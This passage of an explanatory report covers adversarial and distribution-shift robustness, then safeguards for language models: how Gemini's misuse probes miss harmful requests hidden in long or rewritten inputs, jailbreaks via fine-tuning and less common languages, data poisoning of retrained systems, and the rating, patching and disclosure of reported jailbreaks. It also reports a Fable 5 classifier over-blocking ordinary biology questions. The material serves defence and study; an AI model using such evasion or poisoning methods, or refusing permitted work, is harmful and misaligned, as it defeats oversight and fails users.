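Geometry gives a better argument for a common cause. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, began with a linear model, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. If random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes an image across the boundary with probability $\mu$, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

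$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. Noise of that size typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by $0.1\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 5.5$, so an attacker can find an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than the noisy copies are. As in the earlier linear example, random changes mostly cancel out.

The formula predicted the distance to neural networks' nearest errors well, even though their decision boundaries aren't flat. For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured how much noise gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the closest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images fell near the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with its nearest errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

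They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If the classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a mislabelled point. The bound applies to the noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that the clean image is close to an error.

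If the two problems are linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise ($\sigma=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
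| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Both treatments helped greatly with noise and glass blur but did serious harm in fog and under changed contrast, so the average gain of about five points does not reflect how widely the results varied. The harm probably arises because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring pixels, and a network trained to disregard small changes also ignores what remains of the picture. Training on noise also gave some resistance to attack.

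Some natural shifts resemble noise enough for adversarial training to help. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of individual birds and tested them on recordings of whole soundscapes, with different microphones, background noise and overlapping calls. Adversarial training raised the average score on these unaltered recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.44. Their method also perturbs the network's weights during training, which may account for part of the improvement.

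Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained image models were among the few with effective robustness on video. In that setting, a model has to give consistent answers across nearly identical frames, which is close to what adversarial training teaches. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) extends this reasoning to language models, arguing that training on worst-case changes makes decisions smoother and more stable. It cites FreeLB, a method that improved generalisation in most scenarios.

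### How resisting attack can strengthen a shortcut

A network can also become harder to attack by relying more on a shortcut. For example, suppose a model classifies pictures by adding up two weighted features, the object and its background, each scored +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The background usually matches the object. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the object alone, an attacker who can move the input a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ can lower the score by $\varepsilon$. If the model gives each feature a weight of 0.5, a typical picture still scores 1, but the attacker can lower the score by only $0.71\,\varepsilon$ because the same distance must be split between two features.

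The background has made the model more robust to attack, but when an object appears against the wrong background, the score falls from 1 to 0 and the model does no better than chance.

If the limit applies to each feature separately, as with the usual limit on each pixel value, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, and splitting the weight between them no longer reduces the damage. Splitting helps again only if the background varies on a larger scale. With backgrounds scored +3 and −3, a background weight of one sixth contributes as much as before, and the damage falls to $0.67\,\varepsilon$.

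*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) derives this effect for linear regression, then tests for it in 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half were trained against attacks that limit the total distance between the original and altered images, and half against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. On ImageNet-9, where objects are pasted onto new backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. A ResNet-50 trained against attacks limited to a total distance of 5 lost 18.9%.

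Nine of the ten total-distance networks had a larger gap than ordinary networks, compared with five of the ten per-pixel networks. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, where 95% of training pictures show land birds on land or waterbirds on water. All ten total-distance networks and six of the ten per-pixel networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the background didn't match the bird.

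The adversarially trained networks also kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than standard networks did on ObjectNet, which breaks the link between objects and backgrounds, but not on ImageNet-C, which preserves it. Moayeri and colleagues took this as evidence of reliance on backgrounds. This comparison is less convincing, because adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy, and a less accurate model may keep a smaller fraction anyway. If ObjectNet cuts every model's odds of a right answer ninefold, roughly what it did to the ResNet-50 described earlier, a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet keeps 34% of that accuracy, while a model with 60% keeps only 24%. Lower accuracy could widen the background gaps too, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

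Moayeri and colleagues also added a shortcut to CIFAR-10 by tinting images slightly red or green so that the colour helped to predict the class. They kept the tint in the test images. The stronger the link between colour and class, the more accurate the network was under attack. Ilyas and colleagues had traced vulnerability to faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. A background or a tint can be just as irrelevant to the right answer but much harder to reverse, so adversarial training does not discourage the network from using it.

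### What decides between a gain and a loss

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* finds both outcomes in a single model. The researchers trained a linear classifier, used it to alter the training data, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. They tested both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the answer. They varied how strongly that feature was linked to the answer in training and how separable each feature was. Separability is the distance between the two classes relative to the spread within each. For example, a rule based on a feature with a standard deviation of 1 within each class is right 84% of the time if the classes centre on +1 and −1, and 98% of the time if they centre on +2 and −2.

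With total-distance changes, the researchers found no consistent gain. With a separate limit on each feature, the outcome depended on the data.

| Link between spurious feature and answer | More separable feature | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Either | Often higher |
| Strong | Core | Can be higher |
| Strong | Spurious | Can be lower |

A rough calculation suggests that whether an attack favours the core feature or the spurious one depends on how often the spurious feature matches the correct answer. Suppose the core feature is centred on ±1 and the spurious one on ±2, and the attacker can move each by 0.2 against the correct answer. This removes 20% of the core feature's signal. If the spurious feature matches the answer 95% of the time, its average signal is $2\times(0.95-0.05)=1.8$ and the attack removes only 11% of it, so the classifier does better to rely on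 the spurious feature. If it matches 70% of the time, its average signal is 0.8 and the attack removes 25%, which favours the core feature.

The researchers confirmed their results by altering the data at every training step, as in real adversarial training, but they used only synthetic data and linear classifiers. They acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't easily tell which row of the table applies to a set of photographs. Swapping the backgrounds and measuring the drop in performance is more practical.

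### Resistance to attack under shift

Even if adversarial training leaves accuracy under shift unchanged, the protection it gives may weaken when conditions change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust image models by attacking them on shifted pictures, including corrupted images and new collections of photographs. It also tested them against six kinds of attack that they had not been trained to resist. On CIFAR-10, for models trained to withstand limited changes to each pixel value, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points when the pictures shifted. It also fell by an average of 18 points when the attack changed instead, though the drops varied by model. The table shows four of these models.

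| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy, shifted | Under familiar attack | Under familiar attack, shifted | Under unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (2023) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| HAT (2022) | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% |
| HE (2020) | 85.1% | 66.9% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| FBF (2020) | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

Li, Wang and colleagues report that more robust models lose more resistance under shift, and they interpret this as diminishing returns. The loss is larger in percentage points, since BDM loses 26 on shifted images and FBF loses 18. But BDM keeps 63% of its original resistance and FBF keeps 58%, so BDM remains the better defence by a similar proportion. Across many shifts, resistance on the original images closely predicted resistance on the shifted ones.

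There are large exceptions. HAT loses 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9. HE ranks 70th under the familiar attack but third when Li, Wang and colleagues count shifts and unfamiliar attacks together. On average, the models lose 30 points under fog and 32 under changed contrast. The same two corruptions hurt Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

More data, data augmentation and larger models gave little or no help beyond what the trend predicted. Li, Wang and colleagues estimated that existing methods could reach at most 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet pictures. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models under attack and on seven shifted datasets. Within a given architecture, it found a trade-off between resistance to attack and robustness to natural shift. Pretraining on more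 data improved robustness to natural shift.

### Safeguards that meet unfamiliar inputs

Defences against misuse can fail under natural shift even when nobody attacks them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained most of the probes on short inputs. But programmers may give Gemini an entire software project, and the ordinary long inputs in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

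| Detector | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful requests missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
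| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages over every token. If 50 harmful tokens score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is +0.1 over 500 tokens and nearly −1 over 900,000. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the few harmful ones.

MultiMax uses the highest scores instead, which prevents this dilution but gives a long input many more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, an input of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and an input of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The rolling attention probe compromises by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average, so one odd token matters less and distant text can't dilute the score.

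Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore prefer improving the probe's design, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They also tried having Gemini 2.5 Flash check the roughly 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

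The rolling probe was much better than the attention probe at catching long requests, but it barely helped against deliberate disguise. It missed 3.0% of long requests, compared with 87.9% for the attention probe. On short requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, the miss rate fell only from 43.4% to 42.5%. Both probes missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

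Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusal training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular sets of harmless instructions, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

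Language has a similar effect. Deng and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in less common languages as in widely used ones, even when users were not trying to get round the safeguards. Safety training on automatically generated examples in several languages substantially reduced the problem in ChatGPT. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but a developer can run the same comparison on any new model.

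### What one test can indicate about the other

A developer who finds errors under mild random noise should expect an attacker to find errors much closer to the original image. Finding no errors under such noise is far less informative. Suppose a model makes no errors on 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.1$. At 95% confidence, its error rate in that noise is below about 0.03%. By the linear formula, the nearest error could still be only 0.34 away, compared with 0.23 for a model that errs 1% of the time. Reducing the error rate more than thirtyfold may therefore increase the distance to the nearest error by only about half.

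Testing on noisy images can still expose a false defence with little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they disrupted the attacker's search, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. But a defence that works can also fail this test. An adversarially trained digit classifier that did resist small changes was right on only 27.5% of images with scattered black pixels, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary one. Researchers should therefore try a stronger attack on a defence that doesn't help with noise before rejecting it.

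A model's ordinary accuracy often predicts its accuracy under natural shift, but not its resistance to attack. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021), which described the linear trend between these two accuracies, explicitly excludes attacks from it because ordinary models have almost no resistance to them.

A model that withstands attacks should also handle noise and blur somewhat better, but it may still fail in fog. It may also be relying on backgrounds to withstand the attacks, so the developer needs to test it on pictures with the backgrounds swapped. A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs doesn't remove the need for separate tests, because an attacker may be able to make an unfamiliar input look familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Data* treats protecting such detectors as a separate research problem.

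Developers should also test distribution shift and attacks together, since each can weaken protection against the other. For an image model, this means rerunning the attack on foggy or low-contrast pictures. For a chatbot's safeguard, it means repeating the red teaming with long documents, in the languages its users speak, and after every round of fine-tuning.

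## Keeping defences working after release

A model that passes every test before release will still encounter new patients, cameras and attackers. Its developers need to detect ordinary drift, often before they know the correct outputs for the new data, and to learn of a successful attack before many people use it. Drift affects everyday traffic, so samples of that traffic reveal it, but they can miss an attack, which may appear in only one conversation in 100,000.

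### Detecting drift before the outcomes are known

Inputs are available immediately, even when outcomes take a year, so developers can compare recent inputs with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. A two-sample test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution.

Suppose a skin clinic records the brightness of each photograph on a scale of 0 to 100. Five reference photographs score 40, 44, 46, 50 and 55, and five from this week score 52, 58, 60, 61 and 66. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, uses the largest gap between the cumulative shares:

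$$D=\max_t\big|F_{\text{ref}}(t)-F_{\text{new}}(t)\big|$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of a sample that scores $t$ or less. At a brightness of 50, $F$ is 0.8 for the reference photographs and 0 for the new ones, so $D=0.8$. If nothing has changed, all 252 ways of dividing the ten scores into two groups of five are equally likely. Twenty of them give a gap of 0.8 or more, a probability of 7.9%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If the darkest new photograph had scored 56 instead of 52, $D$ would have been 1 and the probability 0.8%.

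With samples this small, one photograph can change the result. In very large samples, even small gaps are significant. With 1,000 photographs on each side, a gap of about six percentage points is significant at the 5% level, and with 100,000 a gap of 0.6 points is enough. A busy service should therefore give more weight to the size of a change than to its statistical significance. It also needs to limit the number of tests, because a program that checks 100 measurements every week at the 5% level will raise about five false alarms a week when nothing has changed.

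Developers first use a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, because a prompt has no single measurement like brightness. Seegmiller and Preum used this method to compare samples of 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 later ones. Of the measures they examined, MAUVE best distinguished real shifts from a random baseline. Its average score between regions was only 0.05, where 1 means most similar. Its scores for user groups and for time periods were similar, although a change of user group did far more harm. A measure of how far prompts have shifted may therefore be a poor guide to the harm caused.

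Developers can also monitor a model's outputs. The diagnostic test described earlier, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, flags 26% of patients when 20% have the disease and 11.6% when 2% do. If only the prevalence has changed, developers can calculate it from the flagged share $f$ as $(f-0.1)/0.8$, without diagnosing any patients. But an equipment fault can produce the same figures. If 2% of patients have the disease and specificity has dropped to about 75%, the test again flags 26%, and the formula wrongly gives a prevalence of 20%.

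A drop in average confidence can be another early sign of unfamiliar inputs. But steady confidence is only weak evidence that a model is still working well, since models often remain confident when they are wrong.

Developers can measure accuracy directly only on labelled cases, so they also need to audit a random sample. If experts check 200 recent cases and find 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from roughly 3% to 10%. If the model's error rate used to be 2%, this is clear evidence of decline. Smaller declines take far more labelling to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, experts would need to label about 1,750 cases. The sample has to include cases in which the model raised no alarm, because complaints and reviews of alarms won't reveal what it missed.

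A monitor that checks only a model's inputs can raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen, and can miss a fall when it happens. The driving model that errs on 1% of daytime pictures and 20% of night pictures would become more accurate if its route changed from half darkness to full daylight, but the change in its inputs would still trigger an alarm. Now suppose a hospital opens a short-stay unit and stops admitting patients with mild chest pain. The nurses' notes look the same as before, but a model trained on earlier admissions now overestimates the demand for beds. This is concept shift, which no comparison of inputs will reveal.

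### What to do about a model that has drifted

The cheapest repair is recalibration, which corrects the model's probabilities and leaves the model alone. A common version adjusts the log-odds of each prediction $p$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Developers need only enough recent outcomes to estimate $a$ and $b$. The overconfident model of postoperative thirst had a calibration slope of 0.58, so setting $b=0.58$ and $a=0$ would turn a prediction of 90% into 78%. Recalibration can't improve how the model ranks patients. It can also miss errors that cancel out. If a model predicts 20% in two wards of equal size, and the true rates are 10% and 30%, its overall calibration looks perfect and the formula leaves both predictions at 20%.

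Retraining can correct the ranking, but the developers should first find out what changed. If a laboratory's results have started to arrive late, retraining adapts the model to the delay, and the model will face another shift when someone fixes the delay. A retrained model may also have new weaknesses that its standard score doesn't show, so the developers should repeat the original stress tests and try the model in the background before it replaces the old one.

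When a model is retrained, the new training data may reflect the old model's decisions. For example, a bank often never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, so its records of confirmed outcomes lack many of the payments its model rated most suspicious. Letting through a small random sample of the low-value payments it would otherwise block would fill this gap at a known cost.

An adversary can exploit retraining. Suppose a system flags any transfer more than 20% above the average of the previous month's accepted transfers. Honest transfers average €100, so the limit starts at €120. A criminal who supplies a tenth of the accepted transfers, each 19% above the latest average, gradually raises that average to about €102 and the limit to just under €123. If the criminal supplies half of them, the average settles at about €123 and the limit at €148. The damage here depends on the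 criminal's share of the data. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, it depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, so developers can't assume that plenty of honest data will protect them against both kinds of attack.

Developers can limit how many training examples any one account contributes, and test each new version on trusted cases that outsiders can't add to. These tests will expose a general loss of accuracy but probably not a backdoor. Developers should also keep the previous version so they can return to it quickly.

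A third response is to restrict use, for example by sending unfamiliar cases to a person. This protects patients only if there are enough people to review those cases. Suppose a hospital normally sends 5% of its 2,000 weekly scans, or 100, to its radiologists. If a new camera makes 40% of the scans unfamiliar, the radiologists have 800 to read and may rush the cases that most need care.

Withdrawing a model stops its errors but also ends any benefit it provided, and staff who have come to depend on it may do worse without it than they did before they had it. Withdrawal can also affect many people whom the original problem didn't involve. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone because US export controls concerned foreign nationals and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Users regained access on 1 July.

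### Reproducing and rating a reported attack

Random audits rarely find attacks. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a successful jailbreak, reviewers who read 1,000 conversations a day will find one about every 100 days. Developers therefore rely heavily on outsiders to report attacks, either privately or through a bounty programme that pays for reports.

The first step after a report is to reproduce the attack. A tester should repeat it several times, send the same requests without the attack technique, and try the attack on other models. In the case that Amazon's researchers reported, Fable 5 had in one instance written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they didn't already have,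 but it is weaker evidence about what the same technique might obtain from Fable 5 with other requests.

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to settle how serious the jailbreak was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS wrote while the model was still offline, recommends a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, rate it, and match the response to the rating. Responses would range from a patch to cutting off public access.

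In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its four components:

- **Capability gain:** what new or restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks.
- **Capability scope:** how broad or powerful that capability is.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
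- **Ease of discovery:** how easily others can find and reproduce it.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that each component gets a score from 0 to 3 and that the rating combines severity with likelihood. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use still gets a low rating if it unlocks nothing new, and one that unlocks something very dangerous can't get a trivial rating just because it is hard to find. The framework covers only jailbreaks for cyber attacks, so it can't yet rate one that gives help with chemical weapons. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026.

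Anthropic had published a similar draft in the summer, in which scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. In one of its hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output provides no capability gain.

It is sensible to decide which jailbreak to fix first by measuring how much more it helps an attacker than existing tools do. But the rating can go out of date as those tools change, and each developer can excuse a weakness by pointing to another company's model that has it too. Dangerous help is still dangerous when several models give it, even if each model adds little to what the others provide.

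### Patching, and checking the patch

Retraining a classifier on a single reported attack teaches it little about the variants that will follow. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues had a language model generate many similar attacks from each one observed, then fine-tuned an input classifier to block them. After seeing one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, their best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds, and by more than 15 on variants that differed from those observed.

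These are large gains from very little data, and they make it realistic to patch a safeguard in hours or days. They don't show that the patched classifier would withstand someone looking for a way round it, because the test variants were not adapted to the patch. The method also works only after an attack has succeeded and the developer has noticed. That may be acceptable when each attack does limited harm, but a developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once a user has them.

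The next check is for new false refusals, which increased with Fable 5's repaired cyber classifier. Anthropic had also accepted false refusals in biology when it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model, so people asking about their own laboratory results often got answers from that model instead.

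Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company repaired the classifier over several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's own tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This figure measures the improvement for ordinary users. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't give the miss rates before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the service became slightly easier to misuse.

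Developers should also retest a patch on variants of the attack that they kept out of the training data. If a classifier blocks 99% of copies of the reported attack but only 70% of the held-out variants, it has mostly learned the original wording. Even if it scores well on both, developers should search for new attacks adapted to the patched system, because the Go program KataGo learned to beat the attacks in its training data and then lost to new ones.

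Tests of each new model should include attacks that worked on earlier ones. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request when no attack was used, but a jailbreak posted publicly for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. Testing a known attack can show that an old weakness remains, though a pass is little evidence that the model will resist new attacks. The company could add filters to its own service, but because it has released the model's weights, it can't patch the copies that other people have downloaded.

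### Who hears about a jailbreak

Developers can fix only the weaknesses they know about, and researchers often have no safe way to report them, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (August 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to them, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers must join either company's bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even weaknesses the company has already fixed.

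Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, including evidence that the jailbreak had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

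Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes:

1. Narrow the agreements, so that researchers keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to inform governments and other affected developers.
2. Publish the criteria for judging severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
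3. Keep reporting channels open all year and for many kinds of harm.
4. Share data on jailbreaks and repairs routinely with other developers.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once, and publish how long repairs take. Its model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

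Google objects that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The results from Peng and colleagues support this for known classes, though a quick patch may not last. A harder problem is that a patched jailbreak may still work after small changes, or on a downloaded model that nobody can update, whereas software companies can often remove a flaw completely. A fixed embargo could therefore end while the jailbreak is still dangerous. This is a good reason to keep prompts secret for longer, but it doesn't justify hiding from governments that a serious jailbreak exists.

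### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Possible measures include backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, as can happen when its decisions shape its next training set.

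The article requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits prompt injection fairly well, because the attacker is usually an outsider, but it fits jailbreaks less clearly, because the person attempting one may be an authorised user.

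These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.
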